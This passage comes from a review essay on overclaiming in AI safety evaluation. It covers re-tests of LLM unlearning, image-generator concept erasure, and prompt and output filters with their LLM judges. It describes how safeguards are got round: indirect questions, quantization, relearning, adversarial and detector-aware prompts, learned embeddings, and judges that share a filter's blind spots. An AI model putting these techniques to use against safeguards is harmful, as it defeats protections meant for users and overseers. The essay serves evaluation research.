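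*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) measures a third kind of gap, the distance to the retrained model (the "oracle"), and claims that its method "ends closest to the oracle". On TOFU's test, the method averages −2.07 on a logarithmic scale where the maximum is 0, while two older methods, NPO and RMU, score about −3.3. The claim is therefore accurate, but the closest method can still be some way from the oracle. The TOFU comparison uses one run of each method, all at the same learning rate (the size of the steps in training). A shared rate is easy for others to repeat but may suit some methods better than others.

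*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports clearly where its method succeeds and fails. For forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors, the p-values are 0.77 and 0.92 on two sizes of model, well above the threshold for passing TOFU's test. At 5%, the method falls below the threshold. One reason the paper gives is that a test with five times as many questions detects differences more easily. By the same reasoning, the success at 1% is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.92 may suggest, because it rests on only 40 questions. The method redirects the model's internal activity while it answers. Yoon and colleagues regard interventions of this sort as external filters because they leave the weights unchanged. A model can therefore pass TOFU's test without losing anything from its weights.

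The word "robustness" is similarly ambiguous in papers on concept erasure. *GrOCE* (2025) tested its method on three image generators with 80 template prompts about Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu, and described the results as "confirming its robustness". Here the word means that the method works on more than one generator. A reader who knows the security literature might think it means that the method withstands attack, which these prompts don't test.

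### One paper's claims against its tables

*KUDA* has tables detailed enough to check. According to the abstract, the method "outperforms most existing baselines" at balancing knowledge removal against the model's other abilities, and the results support this. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues tuned KUDA and RMU to remove dangerous knowledge about equally well, using harmless material close to the dangerous topics as the knowledge to keep. KUDA then scored 54.5% on MMLU and RMU 51.9%.

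The body of the paper goes further, claiming that KUDA removes 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge stored in Zephyr-7B. That figure comes from multiple-choice scores, not from an inventory of what the model knew. Accuracy on biology fell from 63.8% to 29.9%, which is 87% of the way to guessing, and accuracy on cybersecurity fell from 43.8% to 26.8%, or 90% of the way. The harmonic mean of those two reductions, an average that gives more weight to the lower value, is 88.8%. In plain accuracy, KUDA averaged 28.0% and RMU 28.4%, and RMU was slightly ahead on biology.

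In reporting their results on MUSE, Fang and colleagues mix two meanings of unlearning. They define the goal as a model that behaves like a retrained one, but they count forgetting as complete whenever a score falls below the retrained model's. On questions about the news articles to forget, the original model scored 63.4, the retrained model 33.3 and KUDA 0.3. KUDA suppressed the answers very well, but it did poorly by the paper's own definition, because its score was slightly further from the retrained model's than the original model's score was. On the questions it was meant to keep answering, KUDA came close to the retrained model, with 53.1 against 54.7.

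The introduction also gives the loss of other abilities as "only 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP". The second figure is right for Zephyr, whose MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the same calculation gives 4.2% for Llama 3.1 and 5.6% for Qwen 3. For MUSE it gives 7.5% on the books and 3.4% on the news articles, so 3.1% is lower than both. This may be an innocent slip, and anyone with the table can correct it. Readers will find "88.8% of the hazardous knowledge" harder to correct, because they first have to work out that the number describes exam scores.

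### Is the language getting stronger?

A handful of papers can't show whether overclaiming is common or increasing. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, have broader evidence, though only about wording. They counted what they call sensational language, including words that stress novelty, importance or rigour, in NeurIPS abstracts. Between 2015 and 2024, the rate rose from 1.10 to 1.69 expressions per 100 words, a faster rise than in preprints outside machine learning.

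This kind of count includes the word "novel" whether or not the method is new. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. The difference between machine learning and other fields grew faster after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available, so some of the rise may come from these tools rather than pressure to publish.

Readers also cannot tell from the texts whether an overclaim helped a paper get accepted. Rangarajan and Krishnan's NeurIPS sample contains only accepted papers, so they cannot be compared with rejected ones. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) comes closer by comparing the strength of promotional language in papers' introductions with how favourably reviewers judged them. But good results can lead authors to write more boldly and reviewers to give higher marks, so bold language and high marks could rise together even if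 the wording had no effect. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the results would require giving reviewers versions of the same paper that differ only in how much they claim.

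## Re-tests of unlearning in language models

Researchers can run a similar comparison on unlearning methods by keeping the method fixed and changing one feature of the test. If an unlearned model cannot name an author when asked directly but can when the question is asked in another form, the original score measured something narrower than forgetting. Careful researchers also give the changed questions to the model as it was before unlearning, because language models are sensitive to wording in general and part of any change in score may have nothing to do with unlearning.

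### Harmless changes to the questions

Besides counting benchmarks in 72 papers, Thaker and colleagues re-tested several unlearning methods on the popular ones. They assumed the weakest threat model they thought reasonable, in which users ask coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic, cannot see the weights, and do not search for wording that breaks the model. Because these users are not trying to get around the safeguard, a failure counts against almost any claim a designer might make for it.

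Each question in TOFU concerns a single invented author. Thaker and colleagues put two questions into one prompt, one about Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten, and one about Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should still remember. A model retrained without the Abilov data made up an answer about him and answered correctly about Ampomah, as it should. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer, said only that it wasn't sure it could help, leaving the Ampomah question unanswered too. Another method, ECO, uses a separate classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and garbles them before they reach the model. The classifier labelled the combined prompt harmless, and the model named both authors.

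To see how general this was, the team paired retained questions with forgotten ones and scored the answer about the retained author by its overlap with the correct wording. Preference optimization and ECO did well on retained questions alone but much worse on pairs, mostly because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, scored about the same both ways. It was the weakest of the three on single questions, so the usual TOFU comparison would have hidden its one advantage. The score covers only the retained half of each pair, so it measures harm to retained answers but not how often the model reveals the forgotten name.

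In the WMDP experiment, Thaker and colleagues also tested for collateral damage. They took the MMLU questions that a model should still be able to answer and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be unlearned. This change lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy across MMLU by 27% after unlearning with RMU, to little better than guessing. The same model without unlearning lost 12%, so a little under half of the fall was probably not due to RMU. The contrast was sharper in college biology, where the model lost 20% after RMU and 2% without it. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category.

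RMU's original results showed a loss of one percentage point on MMLU. That figure was accurate for questions far from the unlearned topic. But a biology student whose question mentions a virus could get much worse help, and the school that chose the model could not have known this from the original score.

### Passing the test without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that passes much of the TOFU benchmark without changing the model. Nearly every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. The filter searches the question and the answer for the names of forgotten authors and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a fixed apology. It blocked every question about the forgotten authors when there were two or ten of them, and 99.7% when there were twenty, missing one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author.

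Outside TOFU, people share names, and users misspell them or use nicknames. The filter also fails TOFU's criterion, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, because a retrained model would produce a made-up answer where the filter returns an apology. But researchers who use TOFU without the retrained model and only check whether the original answers are gone would see a nearly perfect result.

ECO's success on WMDP had a more accidental cause. Its designers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions, not on the documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning. The test software adds a line to each question naming its topic. The topics to be kept generally contain the word "college", and the dangerous ones do not. The classifier sorted the questions perfectly with this line included, but when Thaker and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. They tested the first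 version of the ECO paper, from June 2024. A classifier they trained on a separate set of WMDP questions still worked reasonably well, so ECO's approach may be sound despite the flawed test.

They cite two papers that trained on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and then claimed success on the same questions, although the dataset comes with separate ones for testing. This is a plain mistake by machine learning standards. The ECO case is more forgivable, because anyone who builds a filter needs examples of what it should catch, and a benchmark that supplies only its test questions leaves designers with few others.

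### Multiple choice against open questions

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first released in October 2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested it on WMDP's biology questions in two formats. The model first picked an option, as usual, and then wrote an answer in its own words. A second model judged whether the written answer contained the correct fact. Before unlearning, 70% of the written answers did.

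After RMU, the model picked the right option 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, which would usually be taken to mean that it knew nothing. But 16% of its written answers were correct, with no options to guess from, which is nearly a quarter of what the original model managed. ELM, a method that trains the model to respond as a novice would, left 38%. An automatic judge graded the answers, with no human grading, and the exact figures depend on the judge. Two other automatic judges put RMU at 12% and 17%, but the overall results for the methods were similar across all three.

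Six of the twelve methods appeared to succeed, leaving 3% or less, but one of them, NPO, also removed much of the model's ability to write a sensible answer about anything. NPO pushes the model away from its original answers. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the model unlearned with NPO repeats a meaningless string of characters. Multiple-choice questions did not reveal this damage because they require only a letter. The damage is easy to see in a check on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

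| Test on Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| Dangerous questions, written answers (lower is better) | 28% | 34% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 72% | 76% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| Mathematics, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |

The two methods look nearly equal in the table's multiple-choice rows, but one of them left a model that cannot solve a single school mathematics problem in writing. Results also carry over poorly from one model to another. NPO left 2% of written answers correct on Llama and 28% on Qwen, while RMU left 16% correct on Llama and 34% on Qwen.

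In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older unlearning method with altered prompts. They report that simple changes raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting score was at most 5.4% (a 1,750% rise multiplies a score by 18.5). On a four-option test like WMDP, guessing would score about 25%, so a score that low would suggest that the unlearned model had stopped giving usable answers. Part of the rise might then come from the model starting to answer again. The result still weakens the original score as evidence of unlearning, because a model that doesn't answer may still have the knowledge.

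### Indirect questions

Users can also recover a forgotten fact by asking about it indirectly. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked a model about a famous person before unlearning and recorded its replies as a network of linked facts. They then used the network to generate questions with increasing numbers of steps. For Stephen King, a one-step question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and a three-step question describes Torrance only as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel.

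One re-test covered twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, unlearning reduced correct answers from 98.6% to 20.1% for one-step questions, from 97.2% to 27.0% for two steps, and from 84.1% to 33.9% for three. The unlearned models did better as the number of steps increased, even though the original model did worse. They retained about 20% of the original's accuracy at one step, 28% at two and 40% at three. Replacing a name in the two-step questions with an alias added another 2.4 points.

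Shah and colleagues examined the model's layers and offer one possible explanation. The answer to a direct question tends to form in the middle layers. With a two-step question, the book appears in the early layers and the author in the later ones. If unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, the model could still answer the two-step question.

The methods also damaged knowledge they should have preserved. Accuracy on facts one step away from the target, such as who the hero of *The Shining* is, fell from 98.9% to 61.7%.

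The study's ranking of the methods agreed well with the rankings from two existing benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.79, where 1 means the same order. Researchers who used those benchmarks to choose between methods therefore probably chose sensibly, even though they overestimated how much the methods had removed.

Other groups have studied indirect questions in more depth. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can infer a seemingly erased fact from related facts it retains, even when its confidence in them is low. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sorts such inferences into six patterns of reasoning, such as ruling out one of two candidates. By the retraining standard, not every such recovery is a failure, since a model retrained without the fact might draw the same inference from what remained.

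### Testing the metrics

All these studies depend on scores, and a score can misrepresent what a model knows. *OpenUnlearning* therefore tested twelve metrics on 60 copies of a small Llama model trained on TOFU. Half of the copies learned the facts about twenty of TOFU's fictitious authors, in the original wording, in paraphrase or as biographies. The other half learned wrong answers, biographies of celebrities, or nothing in place of those facts. The paper checked whether each metric gave higher scores to the copies that had learned the facts.

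A version of TOFU's truth ratio correctly distinguished a model with the knowledge from one without it 95% of the time. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, did so 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model can score well on ROUGE by repeating the sentence pattern of the right answer with the wrong fact in it.

The team then took several hundred unlearned models and kept, for each metric, those that the metric had passed. They compressed these models or briefly retrained them on the forgotten facts. If the facts came back much faster than a model without that knowledge could learn them, the metric had probably missed something. The truth ratio did poorly here, with 0.43 out of 1 on retraining. The best metric overall was extraction strength:

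ES = 1 − k/n

Extraction strength is the fraction of a correct answer that a model completes word for word after seeing the shortest opening it needs. If an answer has 20 words and the model needs the first 15, the extraction strength is 0.25. The metric distinguished the models 92% of the time and scored 0.68 on retraining. These results come from one small model and invented authors, so the metrics might rank differently elsewhere.

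How researchers combine metrics matters as much as which metrics they use. *OpenUnlearning* ranks eight methods by how much they forget, how useful the model remains, and how closely it resembles a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, in tests of whether particular text was in the training data. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first, and GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained data, came last. When the team left out the resemblance to the retrained model, GradDiff came first and SimNPO sixth. GradDiff forgets too much, scoring 0.97 on a scale where higher means less remaining knowledge, while the retrained model scored 0.31. The second ranking therefore places GradDiff well above the model it should imitate. Researchers who chose how to combine the metrics after seeing the scores could make either method win without rerunning any experiments,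 though there is no evidence here that anyone has done so.

### How typical the failures are

The re-tests can't show how often unlearning papers fail overall, because the methods they cover were not chosen at random. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and methods that train refusals recur across studies, presumably because they are well known and have public code. Four studies that find fault with RMU all test the same method, so they are not independent samples of the literature. Fan and colleagues also note that methods outside the twelve they studied may behave differently.

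Re-testers may also run other people's methods badly. Thaker and colleagues trained gradient ascent and preference optimization for one pass through the data with TOFU's default settings, whereas *OpenUnlearning* gave every method 27 tuning trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple methods. Re-testers also have papers to publish. *The Unlearning Mirage* includes a table of benchmarks in which only its own is marked as covering multi-step questions, much as a methods paper presents a gap and then fills it. A re-test in which everything held up would make a less interesting paper, and some may have gone unpublished.

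The scores also don't show why the original tests were weak. ECO's designers could easily have missed the effect of the word "college". A rushed team would produce the same table of results as a careful team that followed the customary benchmark.

### Methods that held up, and casual users

Some methods did fairly well. RMU had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness in Fan and colleagues' comparison and came second in the fuller *OpenUnlearning* ranking, despite its trouble with "SARS-CoV-2". In Shah and colleagues' tests, models treated with a method called ULD correctly answered only 11.2% of one-step questions and 28.1% of three-step questions, and ULD damaged other knowledge less than most other methods did.

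Companies store a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Fan and colleagues found that this hardly changed the multiple-choice scores of models unlearned with NPO and RMU on WMDP. On the books in MUSE, however, NPO's score on the questions it should fail rose from 2.1 to 30.3. In the second case, a company that tested the full-precision model but released the compressed one would release much of the material it thought it had removed.

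Researchers with access to the weights have used stronger tests to recover much of the supposedly removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation with recovery rates above 88%. Newer methods resist such tests better. In Xiao and colleagues' own experiments, an earlier method cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.3%, but a test of this kind brought it back to 55.8%. With two additions, one of them their own, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after the test, and the model's MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original. Because they designed part of what they were testing, an independent re-test would be useful.

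A designer might reply that most users will never touch the weights, and that unlearning is still useful against people who ask casually. Results in *The Unlearning Mirage* support this reply. Even the average method reduced correct answers to direct questions by about four-fifths, and two-thirds of the three-step questions also went without a correct answer. Shah and colleagues are unpersuaded because people often ask indirect questions, for instance when they remember a book's heroine but not its title. They also argue that regulators will want the content to be inaccessible however a user phrases the question.

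The value of a partial reduction depends on how much harm each leak does. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because a company can identify the data it must remove. They are more doubtful about removing dangerous capabilities, which a model may rebuild from harmless knowledge it keeps. But privacy is also where a low failure rate can matter most. Little harm follows if one answer in five still names a novelist the chatbot was meant to forget, but a single correct answer is enough to reveal someone's home address.

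## Re-tests of concept erasure in image generators

An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so a user who sends the same prompt again gets a different picture and another chance of unwanted content. Researchers can fix the noise by setting a number called the seed, which makes a test easy to repeat but can hide failures. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took prompts that had produced no forbidden content with a benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the noise. The erased concept came back in up to 55% of the new pictures, even though nobody had attacked the model or reworded the prompts. That figure is for the worst method tested, and it comes from a paper proposing a remedy for this weakness.

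### Prompts that name the concept

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the old generator that much of this research relies on. ESD retrains the denoising network to steer away from the concept. UCE directly calculates new weights for the layers that connect words to the picture. Receler adds small modules to the network and trains them against adversarial prompts, which are built to bring an erased concept back.

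Weng and colleagues tested the erasure of ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They asked for each by name, using five simple phrasings and 30 seeds, and had an object detector check the 1,500 pictures from each method. The unedited generator drew the requested object 96.1% of the time. Erasure greatly reduced this rate, but the object still appeared in 26.5% of pictures after ESD, 18.5% after UCE and 15.0% after Receler. Cars were the hardest to erase and still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures.

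*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure rate over a wider range of concepts. Each test uses a seed and two matched prompts. One prompt names the concept, for instance a cat on a busy sidewalk, and the other puts a dog in the same scene. A test is usable only if the unedited model draws a cat for the first prompt and no cat for the second. Without this check, a cat that the original model never drew would count as a successful erasure.

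One re-test combined 13 concepts with six erasure methods and used 200 units for each combination, or 15,600 in all. The model still drew the concept after erasure in 21% of these units. The rate is about 25% excluding units where the unedited model had already failed to draw the concept.

Failure rates varied by method. SPEED failed on 40% of its 2,600 units, SDErasure on 25%, two versions of ESD on 19% and 15%, UCE on 13% and MACE on 11%. SPEED and SDErasure, both from ICLR 2026, are the newest of the six, and they did worst on the most basic test. Failure rates also varied by concept. SPEED failed on 92% of the usable units for Van Gogh's style but only 7% of those for Pikachu.

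Some of this may be due to how Shi and colleagues ran the methods. They used the designers' own code but warn that their settings are not universal defaults. SDErasure, for example, failed on 64% of the usable nudity units in the audit, but Shi and colleagues changed less of the network than its designers do when erasing explicit content. The Van Gogh figures are also doubtful, because the program that recognises his style can classify a plain field of thick brushstrokes as his.

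### Descriptions, subtypes and neighbours

Someone who wants a picture of a dog can describe one without using the word. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, company logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. ChatGPT wrote descriptions that avoid the concept's name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and volunteers checked that a sample matched what people understand by the concept. The table gives results for three of the methods on 79 everyday objects.

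| Share of pictures showing the object | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object, requested by name | 94% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Erased object, long description | 77% | 38% | 26% | 30% |
| Similar object that should remain | 95% | 75% | 86% | 79% |
| Random other object that should remain | 94% | 88% | 93% | 92% |

MACE, which combines new weights for the word-to-picture layers with small add-on modules, looks almost perfect when the prompt names the object, while UCE looks the worst of the three. But UCE performs best on long descriptions and does the least damage to similar objects, such as motorbikes after bicycles are erased. A paper that tested only names would have missed both strengths.

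Interpreting results like these requires the unedited model's scores. It produced a recognisable art style from only 11% of the long descriptions, so MACE's 7% is a reduction of little more than a third. MACE cut the rate from 68% to 4% when the prompt included the style's name. Unsafe content was the hardest to erase. The unedited model produced it from 39% of long descriptions, compared with 34% after MACE and 29% after ESD.

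For prompts that name an object, these figures agree fairly well with the other re-tests. UCE failed 17% of the time here and 18.5% in Weng and colleagues' test, and MACE failed on 1% to 5% of the usable object units in Shi and colleagues' audit. But the audit and *EMMA* share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased a broad category and then asked for its members. They arranged 79 objects into 11 categories and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, which gave 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car". After six different methods had erased "vehicle", requests for particular vehicles still produced one in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. All six methods also erased "food" when the prompt used that word, but they still drew a large pizza. In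 seven of the 11 categories, every method left the category visible in more than 80% of pictures. (The paper's introduction gives the number as six and its results section as eight, but its table supports seven.)

A designer could reply that the test erased only "vehicle", and that a company could also list cars, buses and trucks. When Saha and colleagues tried something similar with single objects, erasing variants of "couch" one after another, such as red couches and large couches, worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only "couch". Part of the failure may therefore come from how people use the methods, though a company would need to know that it had to supply such a list.

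Erasure also damaged objects that should have remained. Accuracy on these objects fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to 53% with SPM, another of the six methods, and it fell most for objects closest to the erased one. For instance, after erasing "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The damage was much smaller in *EMMA*, where UCE kept 86% of similar objects and 93% of random ones. The two studies use the same list of objects, but Saha and colleagues' prompts also specify colour, size and material, which may explain some of the difference.

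Erasure made models more likely to attach attributes to the wrong object, which happened in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, for example, a model with benches erased drew a wooden bird. A test that only checks whether the bench is gone would count that picture as a success.

### Adversarial prompts and other inputs

The tests described so far used prompts in ordinary English. Weng and colleagues also gave their three erased models adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a published attack that needs no access to the erased model. They then tried two kinds of input that many image tools accept besides text. One is a learned embedding, an artificial word that a user creates from example pictures, for instance to make the generator draw a particular pet. The other is an inverted picture, an existing image turned back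 into noise so that the generator can redraw or edit it.

| Share of pictures showing the erased object | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, made on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, made on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted picture, made on the unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
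| Inverted picture, made on the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training against adversarial prompts evidently helped, since its failure rate did not rise when Weng and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell. But the rate was 56% when they learned the embedding on the erased model itself, which requires full access to the weights. Someone who reads only the first two rows would greatly overestimate Receler's robustness against a person who has downloaded the model.

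The last two rows are harder to interpret. In these tests, the generator received a picture of an airplane and a blank prompt, so it had little to do except reproduce the picture. The high rates are a problem for a company that offers image editing and has promised that its tool will not output certain things, but they are weaker evidence that the model retains the concept of an airplane. Running the same test on a model trained without images of airplanes would settle that.

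Weng and colleagues also propose an add-on that finds the erased object in the unfinished picture and replaces that area with noise. It reduced the rates from above 92% to between 35% and 54% in tests with inverted pictures made on the erased model, the same kind of input that had motivated the design.

### Probes inside the model

Shi and colleagues then examined whether an erased concept could return without changes to the prompt or the weights. They had full access to each model before and after erasure, and they studied the 67 combinations of concept and method with enough successful erasures. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that responded strongly to a concept in the original model and weakly after erasure. They then supplied the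 original responses of 30 such features to the erased model as it generated images, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen features.

By this test, the concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations. It returned in 26 of the 28 that involved objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 that involved art styles or copyrighted characters and logos. A combination counted toward the 40 if it passed with either of two versions of the probe.

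Some of the cats may have come from the probe rather than from knowledge that survived erasure, because the probe carries information from the original model into the erased one and could bring out a concept that the prompt did not mention. Shi and colleagues say that how much information remains after erasure is still an open question.

The detectors also sometimes accepted loose matches, such as cat fur without a cat. In one check on the painter Georges Seurat, the researchers added "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, and the success rate against one version of ESD fell from 94% to 19%.

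The effect was also much smaller when Shi and colleagues repeated the test on new scenes, with the probe fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the probe's success rate fell from 76% in the original test to 15% on the new scenes (7 of 48 attempts), where the random features never succeeded. They call the larger set of results exploratory, partly because they made some design choices after seeing test results. The audit's simplest finding, the 21% failure rate on direct prompts, does not depend on the probes and is more useful for judging the methods.

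### How attacks became table columns

Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, two prompt-based attacks, appeared in 2024. Their creators wanted to show that erasure methods that did well on ordinary prompts could still fail. Wei and colleagues now list both attacks among the field's benchmarks, and researchers run them on new methods much like any other benchmark. This improves on testing with names alone and lets readers compare new and older methods under the same attack.

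The comparison is uneven, however, because ESD dates from 2023, before either attack existed. Anyone designing a method now can run both attacks during development and adjust the method until the scores are low. A low score may therefore reflect a sounder method or one fitted to those two attacks, and the table does not show which.

The two attacks also test different things. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, Ring-A-Bell used one set of prompts for all the models, so it was a static test. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for new prompts against each model, which makes it considerably stronger. But its creators chose the goal of that search without knowing what later safeguards would look like. If a new safeguard includes a detector, for instance, the search may keep finding prompts that would get past the generator but not the detector. An attack that accounts for the detector would look for prompts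 that get past both.

In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results at each of these levels. Their safeguard does not change the generator's weights. During generation, a detector checks the encoded prompt and the unfinished image, and if it finds signs of unsafe content, a second component shifts the encoded prompt towards a safe meaning. They compared SafeRedir with 11 earlier methods, including AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. The table shows some of their results for nudity.

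| Share of attempts that produced nudity | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn | SafeRedir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Fixed set of adversarial prompts | 38.7% | 27.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, run against each model | 82.8% | 46.9% | 62.5% | 4.7% | 9.4% |

MACE is close to SafeRedir in the first two rows, and a paper with only those rows could reasonably have called MACE robust. Yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it in 62.5% of attempts. AdvUnlearn did slightly worse than MACE on ordinary prompts and far better under the strongest attack. Static tests, even adversarial ones, therefore poorly predicted how these methods would rank against an attacker who can search for new prompts.

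The results also help explain Receler's steady 15% in *M-ErasureBench*, where Weng and colleagues tested only objects. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against Receler in only 15% of attempts for churches, but in 47% for nudity and 61% for Van Gogh's style.

SafeRedir's own results vary in the same way. It removed Van Gogh's style 97% of the time on ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the style in half of its attempts, which was still the lowest rate for any method in the comparison. The attack succeeded only 3% of the time for churches.

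### An attack that knows about the detector

Liu and colleagues then changed UnlearnDiffAtk to evade SafeRedir's detector as well, a step that many authors omit. They repeated the attack with different balances between this aim and the original one. The attack used the detector's internal scores, which is more access than their threat model gives the attacker, who can only send prompts to a finished service. The success rate ranged from 1.6% to 7.8%.

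The result favours SafeRedir, but it is a little strange that the new attack did slightly worse than the unmodified one, which had succeeded 9.4% of the time. An informed attacker could simply have used the unmodified attack. The difference may be chance. It could also mean that the added aim interfered with the search, in which case the new attack was weak and its failure is little evidence that SafeRedir would withstand better-designed attacks.

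These tests of SafeRedir have several limitations. Liu and colleagues ran the detector-aware attack only for nudity, not for Van Gogh's style, where the ordinary attack already worked half the time. The attack took account of the detector but did not specifically target the component that shifts the prompt. Their main attacks all used prompts, so they don't show how well SafeRedir would withstand the learned embeddings and inverted pictures in *M-ErasureBench*. The results on fixed adversarial prompts also used fixed seeds, which Komaei Koma and colleagues found could hide failures. SafeRedir's designers ran all of these tests themselves.

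SafeRedir is also a separate module of about 50 megabytes. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage because a company can add the module to several versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining them. But anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can leave the module out, as they can with a filter.

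## Re-tests of filters on training data, prompts and outputs

Filters on prompts and outputs are meant only to ensure that people who use a company's service seldom get unwanted material, since anyone with the weights can leave the filters out. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from ever learning the material, which should also protect against people with the weights. The two kinds of filter therefore need different tests.

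### When the judge shares the filter's blind spots

Tests of deployed filters can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which ones are harmful. The judge's mistakes can make a filter look better than it is.

Suppose an attack draws 100 harmful answers from a model, one for each of 100 requests. An output filter blocks 80 of them, so the true attack success rate is 20%. The researchers then check the remaining 20 answers with a judge that misses one harmful answer in five. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the filter's, it will flag about 16 of the 20, and the researchers will report 16%. But if it misses exactly the answers that the filter misses, it will flag none of them, and the researchers will report 0%. In both cases the judge would catch 80 of the original 100, so checking its accuracy beforehand would not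 reveal the problem.

The overlap is complete when the filter and the judge are the same. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found that an output filter could essentially "solve" the benchmarks of the time by rejecting whatever the benchmark defined as unsafe. They also tried an exact definition, in which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". Retraining the model and filtering its prompts both failed to keep the word out, while searching the output for it works perfectly. Harmful content has no such definition, so a filter that always matches the judge will also repeat the judge's mistakes.

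Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base design, and between more accurate models. Choosing more accurate judges may therefore not remove the overlap.

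*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human readers. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three had all got wrong, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. Two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis, are also sold or shared as filters, so researchers could easily use closely related models as both filter and judge. Nobody appears to have counted how many published results have this flaw.

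Automated judges can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human readers reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. An attack that makes thousands of attempts triggers many of these false alarms, so its reported success rate can be far too high. The readers saw only flagged answers, so the comparison cannot show how much harm the judges missed.

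Some judges refuse to grade an answer, often because it is harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) calculates that counting these ungraded answers as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

Even an accurate count of refusals may give a filter too much credit, because the model behind it also refuses some requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the filter's refusals from the model's. The same filter produced none, a little under half or nearly all of the refusals, depending on the form of the request and what the researchers let the filter read. It produced nearly all of them only when it could read the plain request behind a disguised prompt, which a filter in a real service never sees.

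### Small samples and inconsistent methods

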